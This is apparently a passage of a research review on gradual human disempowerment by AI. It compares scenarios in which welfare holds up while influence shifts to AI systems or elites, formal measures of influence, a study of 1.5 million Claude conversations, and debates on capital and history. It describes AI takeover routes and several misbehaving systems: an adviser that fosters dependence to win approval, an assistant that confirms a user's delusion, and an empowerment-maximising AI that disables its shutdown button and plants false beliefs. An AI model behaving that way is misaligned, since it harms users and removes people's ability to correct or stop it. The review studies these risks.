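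L Rudolf L roughly calculates how much growth it would take for a small share of billionaires' wealth to make everyone comfortable. If American billionaires gave away 1 per cent of their wealth, it would first have to double sixteen times, or grow about 70,000-fold, for the gift to come to $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months, but about 375 years if it grew by 3 per cent a year. The comfort therefore depends on explosive economic growth as well as the billionaires' generosity, and L Rudolf L says that even material comfort could be in doubt if growth is slower or if the transition actively disempowers much of the world.

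Several readers of the essay doubted that the owners of capital would keep control. One observed that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic despite having more money, data and computing power. L Rudolf L could reply, based on his argument, that Google's rivals succeeded through talented people, whom copied AI researchers would make unnecessary. Another reader raised a harder problem, much like that of Christiano's investors, that an owner's AI advisers may really make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a historical reason for doubt. English landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

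### The intelligence curse

L Rudolf L is the pen name of Rudolf Laine. A revised version of his essay became a chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* about four months later, so the two are not independent accounts. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Drago and Laine define the intelligence curse as what happens when large, powerful organisations such as states and companies get general AI and so lose their incentive to invest in people.

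Drago and Laine begin with a large company. It first hires fewer junior staff, because AI handles the simplest tasks. Then it stops hiring them, and after a bad quarter it dismisses those who remain. Each new generation of AI takes over a higher layer of jobs until only the top executives are left, and at some firms the board eventually replaces them too. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement. They admit that the last step is the most speculative, and that regulation, unions or cautious managers could slow the process.

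Jobs matter to Drago and Laine's argument mainly because they give workers bargaining power. Silicon Valley companies have given their engineers pool tables, free meals and laundry service, perks that may keep an engineer from leaving for a competitor. A company that doesn't need engineers has no reason to offer them. Drago and Laine apply the same reasoning to states and schools. They grant that parents may always want human teachers, but argue that the state will no longer have an incentive to pay for schools.

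Drago and Laine quote the economist Matthew Barnett, who guessed a roughly 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence level before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These forecasts are only about wages, and people with other income could still live well. But Drago and Laine doubt that most people would have other income. They write that regular people will not be able to support themselves, and will at best rely on charity from the powerful and at worst get no help at all. Even in their best case, Norway, they don't trust the comfort to last, because people without power have no way to protect it.

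Laine's account became darker after the original essay. In December 2024 he wrote that, given sufficiently strong AI, "this is not a risk about insufficient material comfort". The revised chapter, four months later, omits that sentence, the calculation about billionaires, and an assumption that a universal basic income has passed, "so no one is starving". The argument about power barely changed, which suggests that it never depended on people being comfortable.

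Drago and Laine expect humans to run the powerful organisations, "at least for a while", and to use the economy for their own ends, such as settling Mars or pleasing themselves. Their account differs from Kulveit and colleagues' mainly in who has power at first. Drago and Laine also think that much of the economy could eventually run in loops without human consumers, so the two accounts converge over a longer period. They do not think any of this is inevitable, and most of their proposals aim to keep people economically useful.

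### A few years rather than generations

Mowshowitz starts from the optimistic assumption that developers have made AI systems that do what their users want. He calls reaching that point Phase 1. In Phase 2, everyone has an obedient superintelligence, and anyone who insists on understanding and approving its decisions loses to someone who doesn't. He thinks many AI systems would soon belong to nobody, because people would deliberately set them free to pursue a goal more efficiently.

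The AI systems would end up with the resources, but Mowshowitz doesn't think they would be in charge either. They would compete with one another so hard that they couldn't protect anything that made them less competitive, including humans. He thinks people would be unlikely to survive this phase for long.

Mowshowitz distinguishes between when humanity irrecoverably loses control and when people die. He quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz finds this plausible. On those estimates, people would live for 5 to 19 years after losing control. Any comfort would have to fit into that period, and Mowshowitz says very little about how people would live during it. He allows that humanity could plan for a future it did not control and still get a good result,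 but thinks this would be extremely hard, especially if people lost control by accident.

### Prosperity as part of a definition

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is a failure-mode analysis that traces the steps by which something could go wrong and the barriers that would have to fail. It distinguishes three endpoints: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. In the third, humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki say explicitly that this could happen while people survive and prosper.

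The definition is demanding. Suppose a country lets AI systems make every public decision, but its citizens can end the arrangement by referendum, and the systems would comply. Those citizens are very dependent, but they have not reached the endpoint. If the referendum still exists but nobody could run the country after a vote to leave, they may have reached it without any change in the law. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs more evidence than the fact that people have delegated a great deal.

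They also show how a risk estimate can miss the comfortable case altogether. Let E be any of the three endpoints and C a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. Then:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Many people who estimate risk consider only the first term, which combines the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that humanity fails to recover from it. Leaving out the second term assumes that humanity cannot slide into permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding all three endpoints afterwards is 70 per cent, the first term is 3 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe belongs in the second term and raises the total to 8 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, since Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates.

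Sienicki and Sienicki claim only that prosperity would not rule out the endpoint. They do not forecast that people will be prosperous or that they will lose power, and they caution against treating such possibilities as established forecasts.

### Comparing the accounts

The table sets out what each account claims. "Unspecified" means that the writer makes no clear claim.

| Account | Measured welfare | Real welfare | Who ends up with influence | Comfort: phase or end state? |
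|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* (2019) | High throughout, later because AI systems work to keep it high | Rises at first, then uncertain because of manipulation and theft | AI systems | A phase, possibly a short one |
| L Rudolf L (2024) | High in the best case | Very good in the best case, uncertain under an aristocracy, nil if humans go extinct | A small elite that owned capital early | The end state in the best case only |
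| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | GDP looks healthy in both the milder and the harsher version | May match today's in the milder version; hardship, manipulation or tyranny in the harsher one | AI systems, and institutions that nobody steers | Open; extinction is a plausible end |
| Drago and Laine (2025) | Output grows while wages collapse | Good in the best case, otherwise charity or destitution | States, companies and AI developers, with humans in charge at first | The end state in the best case only, and insecure even then |
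| Mowshowitz | Unspecified | Unspecified while people survive | AI systems in competition, with none of them in charge | A phase of years, probably ending in extinction |
| Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) | Can be high | Can be high | Unspecified, except that humanity has lost it | Can be the end state, but they make no forecast |

None of these writers predicts lasting comfort as the likely result. They describe comfort as a best case, a milder version, an early period or part of a definition, and people who quote them often leave out that condition. The most common mistake is to quote an account's comfortable phase as its ending. "People really will be getting richer for a while" becomes a prediction of lasting wealth when "for a while" is cut. L Rudolf L's Norway scenario is mistaken for his forecast, although he only ranked it above an aristocracy and extinction. The cattle that are "fed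 and housed" sound like an example of comfort without power, but Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of absolute disempowerment, and industrial farms do not keep cattle for the cattle's benefit.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to L Rudolf L, gives the likely result of his argument as "eternal stagnant wealth inequality", provided that humankind survives. This fairly describes two of his three outcomes, and the condition covers the third, but it leaves out his main concern. L Rudolf L later added a note saying that many readers had thought he was mainly worried about inequality between people. He had chiefly meant that society would have less reason to care about people at all, which would threaten poor and moderately rich people alike.

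## How to measure influence separately from welfare

Statistics offices publish average incomes every quarter, but not how much say people have over what happens to them. Testing whether influence has fallen while welfare has held up requires a definition of influence that does not refer to how well people live, and something observable that would change if influence changed.

### Power over people and power to do things

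In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over people from power to bring things about. Someone has power over another person to the extent that they can get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. They have power to bring things about to the extent that they can do a wide range of things. This second kind of power can grow for everyone at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and so be able to do far more, and the patients she cures can do more too. Power over people need not disempower them, as when a basketball coach directs players with their consent and for their benefit. But when one party gains illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls domination, the other always loses.

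Bales points out that arguing that people will lose power because AI systems gain it confuses two meanings of power: being able to do more, and gaining at others' expense. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This is only a reason to expect AI systems to be able to do more, and people would lose power as a result only if some further condition also held.

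AI systems might try to control people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. The systems would have to be strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force would also have to serve them better than trade, which it often does not do between countries. AI systems might instead ignore people and take the land, energy and materials that people need. Bales thinks this would do serious harm mainly if some systems had goals so large and long-term that no amount of resources would be enough. He considers the existing arguments for these conditions speculative.

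Bales writes about takeover and sets aside cases in which many systems with modest goals together produce the same result. Slow failure consists largely of such cases, so his conditions are a poor test of whether slow failure will happen.

His account of what people can lose is more useful here. Besides domination, he describes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build good day-to-day lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. In one of his cases, people keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. The people are not incapacitated and need not be under anyone's orders, but they have no say in almost everything that happens. Bales leaves open whether to call this disempowerment, because he finds it hard to separate that question from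 whether the outcome is bad. A judge only needs to know that one of these losses can occur without the others. Incapacitation would probably show up in measures of welfare, but disenfranchisement might not.

### Two formal measures

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could reach. A goal here is any condition of the world that somebody might want, and it makes no difference whether this person wants it. For each goal, C is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Estimating C takes a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of one another. Individual power, in bits, is then

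I = log₂ (C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

with one term for each possible goal. The square makes reliable options count for more than chancy ones. (The general formula allows other exponents above 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is the natural choice.) Someone who can be sure of reaching whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits, so each extra bit means twice as many goals. With two certain options a person has 1 bit. With four options and only an even chance of getting the chosen one, the sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the person has 0 bits.

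Averages can hide a loss of influence just as they hide poverty, so Heitzig and Potham combine individuals in a way that protects the weakest:

P = −log₂ (2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where a larger ξ gives more protection. Suppose ξ is 2 and two people have 1 bit each, which makes P equal to 1. If one of them rises to 20 bits while the other falls to 0, their average rises from 1 bit to 10, but P falls to about 0. A society in which a few owners of AI could do almost anything, and everyone else could do nothing, would score very badly.

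The measure counts every goal equally, which is a serious weakness in comfortable scenarios. Imagine someone who can have any of 1,000 products delivered and can also bring about any of ten changes in how their town is run. That makes 1,010 goals, or just under 10 bits. If AI-run factories double the range of products while the person loses all influence over the town, there are 2,000 goals, or almost 11 bits, so the person's measured power has risen. A judge could avoid this by counting civic goals separately, since those fall from ten to none, but someone has to decide which goals are civic.

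Heitzig and Potham also intend their measure as something for an AI system to increase, though they have so far analysed only simple imaginary situations. They calculate that such a system would usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. They also think it might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would make them less able to achieve their goals. So a measure of power can itself become a proxy, and an AI system that tries to increase it may behave in ways people don't want.

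*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice. In Oberman's example, a driver starts asking an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later could not work out the route without it. Every journey may have gone well. Oberman uses ε for the fraction of behaviour that simply follows the advice, and defines a person's power as what they could still guarantee whatever the adviser said. He takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does. As long as the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway, a higher ε never increases this power and often reduces it.

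Oberman's disempowerment index compares the value a person could have secured alone at the outset with the value they can expect while taking the advice, both judged by the goals they had at the start:

Dis = value alone at the start − value with the adviser

The index has three parts. Displacement is how far the person's prospects without the adviser have worsened since the start. Channel loss is the gap between what they could now achieve alone and what they can guarantee while relying on the adviser. Oberman adds these two and subtracts a credit for an adviser that treats the person better than it might have. The credit can make the index negative.

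### A farm with a generous manager

Suppose a farmer can grow any of four crops, each certain to succeed. The best is worth 6 to her, so she grows it. She then signs a contract with an AI service that chooses the crop and gives her detailed instructions, which she always follows. The service finds a way to grow a new crop worth 9, but it could just as easily have told her to leave the fields bare, which would be worth 0.

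| | Farming alone | With the service |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 6 | 9 |
| Crops she can choose to bring about | 4 | 1 |
| Power on Heitzig and Potham's measure | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| Payoff she can guarantee | 6 | 0 |

Her payoff has risen by half, and her power has fallen from 2 bits to 0. Oberman's index is 6 − 9 = −3, which looks like an improvement because the credit for the service's generosity (9) exceeds her channel loss (6). Channel loss is 6 because she can now guarantee herself nothing. Displacement is 0 because she could still earn 6 alone if the contract ended.

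A few years later she sells her tractor, so farming alone would now earn her only 2. Displacement is now 4, channel loss is 2 and the credit is 9, so the index is still −3. Next season the service finds a better use for the land and gives her 3. The index rises to +3, although only her payoff changed that season. The complete index therefore signals trouble only once the person is worse off than she would have been alone. Someone who wants to track influence should leave out the credit and use displacement plus channel loss, which was 6 from the day she signed.

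The farmer might also forget how to farm. Oberman acknowledges that his index leaves out this loss of skill because it always compares her with the competent person she was at the start. He warns that his results concern one person's relationship with one adviser and do not extend to a whole society.

### Indicators for whole societies

Nobody can calculate C for every goal of every citizen, so any measure of a country's influence has to use cruder indicators. Kulveit and colleagues propose some for the economy, culture and the state. The table lists each one with an obvious way it could mislead.

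| Indicator | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Owners without jobs who still direct their companies; paid workers who only carry out an AI system's instructions |
| AI's share of GDP, as a category apart from labour and capital | Who directs the AI systems and keeps the proceeds |
| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Boards that approve recommendations they cannot assess |
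| Amount that AI systems spend without supervision | Supervisors who never refuse anything |
| Distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Whether the owners of the AI-heavy industries have any real say |
| Share of popular content made mainly by people | Who decides what audiences see |
| Number and depth of people's relationships with AI | Whether an AI companion changes what the person believes or does |
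| Tests of how well AI can persuade, stir emotions and invent ideologies | What the systems in use do with these abilities |
| Complexity of legislation | A short, clear law that gives an AI-run agency unlimited discretion |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Whether officials could still overrule it |
| How well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | AI's effect on what voters ask for |

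Most of these indicators could move while incomes rise. But nearly all of them measure how much AI does, while influence depends on whether people could make it do something else. For example, a shopper whose AI agent buys the groceries adds to unsupervised spending but can switch the agent off at any time. A minister who signs every AI-drafted order may be unable to govern without AI, yet those orders don't count as decisions made by AI. The open research questions listed by Kulveit and colleagues include how to distinguish helpful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence and where the tipping points lie.

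The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is the indicator closest to influence, because it measures whether outcomes change when people ask for something different. It is also among the hardest to measure, because every vote will seem to work if nobody proposes anything that the AI-run parts of the state would resist.

Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how influence passes between the economy, culture and the state, for example by measuring AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation. Otherwise, researchers could record a modest change in each area of a country and miss that the changes were speeding each other up.

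### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The largest body of direct evidence concerns individuals and comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

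Sharma and colleagues' definition differs from both formal measures. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone might believe that a forest is worthless scrubland, absorb the view that jobs matter more than wildlife, or send the council an AI-drafted comment that does not express their real position. They deliberately leave out how many options a person has, and say that even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense, by understanding the situation and acting on their own values within it. Such a prisoner still has hardly any influence, so the study measures something that influence may depend on rather than influence itself.

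Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, the researchers mainly rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, but may use that position entirely for the patient's good. One AI model first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To avoid reading individual users' messages, the researchers used a tool that summarises groups of similar conversations. More than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, and the first filter kept almost 90 per cent of the conversations it should have kept.

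Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Risk in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing value judgements to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing value-laden actions to the AI | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case of distorted belief, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. A user who systematically leaves moral questions to the AI is a severe case of handing over judgement, and one who lets it make decisions across many parts of their life is a severe case of handing over action. In one common pattern, users asked Claude for whole scripts to send to people they were dating, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

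The rates varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, the most common subject. Rates also rose when the user was vulnerable, was emotionally attached to the AI, depended on it to function, or treated it as an authority. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability.

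The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs because of the AI and acted on them in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions that conflicted with their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably minimums, because people who regret a message may never tell the AI, and people who still believe a falsehood don't know that anything is wrong.

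Severe cases are rare, but AI companies handle enormous numbers of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the study's rates would imply about 76,000 conversations a day with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The number of people affected could be much lower, since one user might account for dozens of those conversations.

In more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, moderate or severe risk became more common over time, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but unfolded over several months. People may have grown more willing to confide in an AI, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Users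 may also have had fewer basic errors to complain about as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those they rate. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it does not establish that AI is weakening people's judgement more than it used to.

### Approval as a guide to control

For all three kinds of risk, conversations where the risk was moderate or severe got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have gone on to act against their values or accept judgements that were not their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average. People can regret bad advice only if they find out it was bad, and those with false beliefs usually had not.

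Oberman's model gives one reason approval might mislead. He assumes that people who already rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. An adviser that aims for approval can then gain more of it overall by giving slightly less useful answers that deepen reliance, as long as the relationship lasts long enough for the later gains to outweigh the early losses. In his numerical example, the best strategy in sessions of 15 exchanges is always to answer as helpfully as possible, while in sessions of 16 it is to build some reliance first. The exact threshold depends on the numbers he chose. The conversation data fit his assumption about approval but do not test it, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

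Developers use human ratings to train AI systems, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether this would make disempowering replies more common. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. Training with such a model might therefore not cause these replies, but it would not eliminate them either. This result is rough because the prompts were artificial and the automated grader was inconsistent.

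High approval is thus poor evidence that people remain in control, at least in personal conversations, but that doesn't make it evidence that they have lost control. Many people like having someone else draft a difficult message, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. People also chose whether to give ratings, and those who did probably had unusually good or bad experiences.

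The study can show very little about whole societies. It covers one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a user from one month to the next or track changes in institutions such as parliaments and labour markets. Sharma and colleagues say that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Citizens might hold accurate beliefs, know their own values and act on them whenever possible, and still have no influence over an economy that does not need them. Chatbots could also badly mislead a few thousand people a day in a country whose voters still control the government.

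The researchers suggest a connection. People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone, and if they increasingly pass on the AI's judgements as their own, important work will stop expressing human values long before AI replaces the workers. That is plausible, but testing it would take data from workplaces, and this study looked at consumer chats.

### Whether delegating to a well-aligned AI is a loss

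Counting the decisions AI makes measures lost influence only if people have less influence over a decision once AI makes it. Tom Davidson disputes this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that a well-aligned AI could handle many problems better, and that handing decisions to it could "increase our effective control of the situation". He says refusing to do so might be a grave mistake, and compares keeping people in charge of big decisions to leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old.

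A town that keeps flooding illustrates his point. The residents vote for better defences every four years, but the council builds the walls in the wrong places. The residents then put an AI system in charge of the defences, and the flooding stops. They now make fewer decisions about walls, but they can keep the town dry, which they had wanted for decades and never managed. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, the residents' power has risen because they are more likely to reach that goal.

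But suppose the residents later decide they would rather have a river beach, even with some flooding. If the system builds the beach, it extends their influence. If it keeps the walls because it calculates that dry houses are better for them, it may protect their welfare, but it overrules them. Delegation increases people's influence when their requests still determine the result and they can take the task back. Good performance does not show that either condition is met. Davidson sometimes switches between welfare and influence, writing that what matters is whether decisions are good for humans or what humans would have wanted. Whether people lose something by being overruled for their own good is a separate moral question.

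Jan Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would be aligned to. If government AI systems serve the state as an institution, he argued, no particular human will have real power over them, and officials will just approve what they propose. If the systems serve a specific person, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. He doubted that formal authority would remain effective in either case. British customs officers have collected money in the monarch's name for centuries. Early monarchs had a lot of say over this revenue and could spend it, but today's monarch has almost no say over it.

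Davidson responded that leaders would see this coming and adjust the AI's goals, and that an AI aligned to the state ought to pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. The point about protection is a good answer to fears about welfare but does not help much with influence, because a state can protect people who have no say in how it does so. The point about leaders is stronger, since there are few of them and they have strong reasons to stay in charge. But it would preserve their influence rather than the public's. Davidson accepts that AI could well concentrate power in a small elite, and doubts only that everyone would lose it. He roughly guesses that a scenario in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

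Kulveit's two options also leave out a third, Davidson's proposal that every citizen could have an AI to represent their own political interests. That would address the question of whom the AI serves far better than a single government system would. People would still need a way to tell whether their AI was being truthful, and they would have to want a truthful one.

Davidson constructs a scenario in which about twenty leading AI companies compete for customers, and people increasingly prefer systems that flatter them and play down what humanity is losing. Truthful systems remain on sale, but most people dismiss the warnings from these systems as an attack on their choices. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected give it a little support, because the users whom Claude had apparently misled were among the satisfied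 ones. But those users were a tiny fraction of the total, and they had not been offered a truthful rival.

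## Whether comfort would last once people have no leverage

A household that can no longer sell its work has three other ways to pay for food and housing. It can live on capital, meaning assets such as shares, land or machines that earn money for their owner. It can live on transfers, which a government pays out of taxes. Or it can live on goodwill, meaning gifts from people or AI systems, given without anything in return.

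People who live on capital, transfers or donations can lose them through someone else's decision. A government can confiscate capital, a court can stop enforcing ownership, and a company's managers can keep the profits. Whoever controls the budget can cut transfers, and a donor can lose interest. People with jobs face the same risks, but they can fall back on their wages. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asked why property rights would matter more after automation than they do now. A defender of the original argument replied that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

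People might still earn wages under full automation, which Trammell and Patel define in *Capital in the 22nd Century* as a world with abundant capital in which machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute. They note that people might still work in such a world, possibly for very high pay. Comfort would then be fairly safe, so the harder case is one in which most people can't earn a living.

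### Living on capital

Davidson thinks people would stay rich because they own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, anyone can create more workers by building more computers, and competition should push wages down to the cost of running the systems, leaving the systems nothing to save. If they still earn more than that, people can tax their income at over 50 per cent and share out the money.

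One reader objected that the argument about running costs would also show that companies can never grow, since competition pushes their revenue towards their expenses too. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the surplus and gain a lasting advantage. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably not fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close. The tax is a weaker safeguard because it assumes that people still control taxation, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

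Trammell and Patel explain why ownership would matter much more than it does today. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, each extra machine earns less, while workers become scarcer relative to capital and better paid. This has helped keep capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20 and 40 per cent. Once robots can use the hammers, extra capital stays useful no matter how much there is, and nearly all income goes to the owners.

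Most people own very little. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Poorer people who do have wealth tend to have it in a house, which plays no part in building or running AI. Trammell and Patel suggest that a fully automated economy might settle at an income Gini of about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

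Davidson concedes most of this and claims only that some humans would stay rich. His argument is a reason to doubt that all of humanity would lose its wealth, but it gives little reason to think that a family that rents its home and owns no shares would stay comfortable, since that family would need transfers or goodwill.

The gap might also widen. Astral Codex Ten summarises an argument that everyone would have roughly equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and the distribution of wealth would freeze. Trammell and Patel expect the fortunes of the rich to grow faster, because some of the best investments are open only to large private investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent recently. A reply under Davidson's post pointed out that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada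 had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with AI advisers. In a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could probably never earn it back.

### Law, and the comparison with retirees

Matthew Barnett, the economist whose wage forecasts Drago and Laine quote, makes a more general case for lasting comfort. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* describes a peaceful future in which humans and AI systems share power and both benefit. Barnett accepts that AI systems could become far more powerful than people, but thinks the law could still protect people. Retirees already live comfortably without working, on savings, investments and state pensions. People without jobs could likewise own land, businesses and shares, and trade them or the income from them with AI systems.

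Barnett adds that everyone is already helpless against the rest of society. If all your neighbours decided to rob you, you could not stop them, but courts and police protect you, so you probably don't worry about it. A person might be just as safe among AI systems that followed a common set of laws.

The comparison with retirees is less reassuring than it looks, because retirees vote and their children pay taxes and serve in the police. Workers also have a selfish reason to support pensions, since they expect to grow old. AI systems would not have this reason to protect human pensioners, because they will never become pensioners themselves.

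AI systems might still have reason to protect property in general, because they would presumably trade with one another, and seizing one group's property could frighten other owners. But societies have often respected property among insiders while taking it from outsiders. The British in New Zealand had a working law of property when they confiscated Māori land. Barnett's argument therefore depends on AI systems treating humans as insiders, which they might do if people built the legal institutions early and AI systems developed within them. Critics reply that chimpanzees could not have drafted a law that kept humans out of their forests, although people have the advantage of designing the AI systems.

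### Aristocrats and kings

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave two historical examples in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, but they still missed out on most of the new wealth. English kings once held absolute power and owned everything, and their successors are figureheads with very little room to act.

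*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) explains how this can happen to people who begin with nearly all the capital. The most valuable capital shifted from farmland to factories and railways. Landowners could have tried to diversify, but most of the growth came from new firms, many of which needed little outside money. An industrialist might buy one mill with a small loan and use its profits to buy the next.

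Landowners also undercharged industrialists. A landlord knew how much wheat a field could yield, so he could set a farmer's rent high enough to leave the farmer almost nothing. But he had no idea how much a factory on the same field would earn. The industrialist did, so he could pay less rent than the factory could support and keep the difference. AI systems that understood a new industry better than their human investors could build up their own savings in the same way, even if people owned everything at the start.

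Even a small loss in each round of investment would eventually erode the original owners' share of the total. If they keep 99 per cent of their previous share each round, it halves after about 69 rounds. If they keep only half each time, which Beren thinks is closer to what happens in real economies, they have about a tenth of 1 per cent of their original share after ten rounds. Rapid growth shortens the rounds. Beren also points out that shareholders have little control over the managers who run their companies, so people could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

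The owners would not necessarily become poor. Beren thinks people would probably live much better during this period than they do now, and that governments on Earth would keep paying them for some time after their economic power declined. As Duvenaud understands it, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Beren thinks their descendants are probably no worse off than they would have been without industry, since a modestly rich person with a country house today has medicine and travel that no medieval lord could buy. Both could be right, because Duvenaud is talking about the aristocrats who lived through industrialization.

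The historical record is also less clear than either of them suggests. When Beren posted the essay on LessWrong, one reader replied that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles among 170 to 190 million people, and today's British peers are a tiny remnant of them. A third reader wanted a chart of what became of the typical aristocrat, but nobody had one. Whatever the average was, a ruined lord's grandson could become a lawyer or a bank clerk, an option that people who lost their capital in an automated economy would not have.

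Kings are a worse example of a gradual loss of power. A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and that James II lost his throne after defying Parliament. The French revolutionaries then executed Louis XVI. Later British kings had seen what happened to rulers who resisted, and they gave up their remaining powers peacefully. Their comfort did outlast their power, since they kept their castles.

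The aristocrats might also have done better if the industrialists had worked for them. One LessWrong commenter argued that if alignment works well and costs little, people would have AI systems as capable as any rival and wholly devoted to their interests. It would be as if aristocrats who held 90 per cent of the capital also had 90 per cent of the industrialists working to make them richer. I think this is the best objection to the comparison. Beren himself sees little economic reason to build AI systems that pursue their own long-term plans, and expects them to come mainly from mistakes, hostile people or a slow drift towards greater autonomy.

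Even if AI were perfectly obedient, how much people save would still matter. Suppose humans own 99 per cent of all capital and their holdings grow by 14 per cent a year, while the 1 per cent owned by AI grows by 20 per cent. The AI's holdings would match the humans' after about 90 years. The result is the same whether the humans are worse investors or earn the same 20 per cent and spend part of it on living well. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to whoever starts rich, saves the most and takes the right amount of risk. They are writing about people, but an AI system that owned property and had few wants would fit the description well.

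### Growing richer and affording less land

Suppose that people receive all of the world's income today. Total output then grows by 20 per cent a year, while the human share of income shrinks by 5 per cent a year. After 50 years:

- total output is 1.20⁵⁰, or about 9,100 times higher;
- the human share is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7 per cent;
- human income is 9,100 × 0.077, or about 700 times higher.

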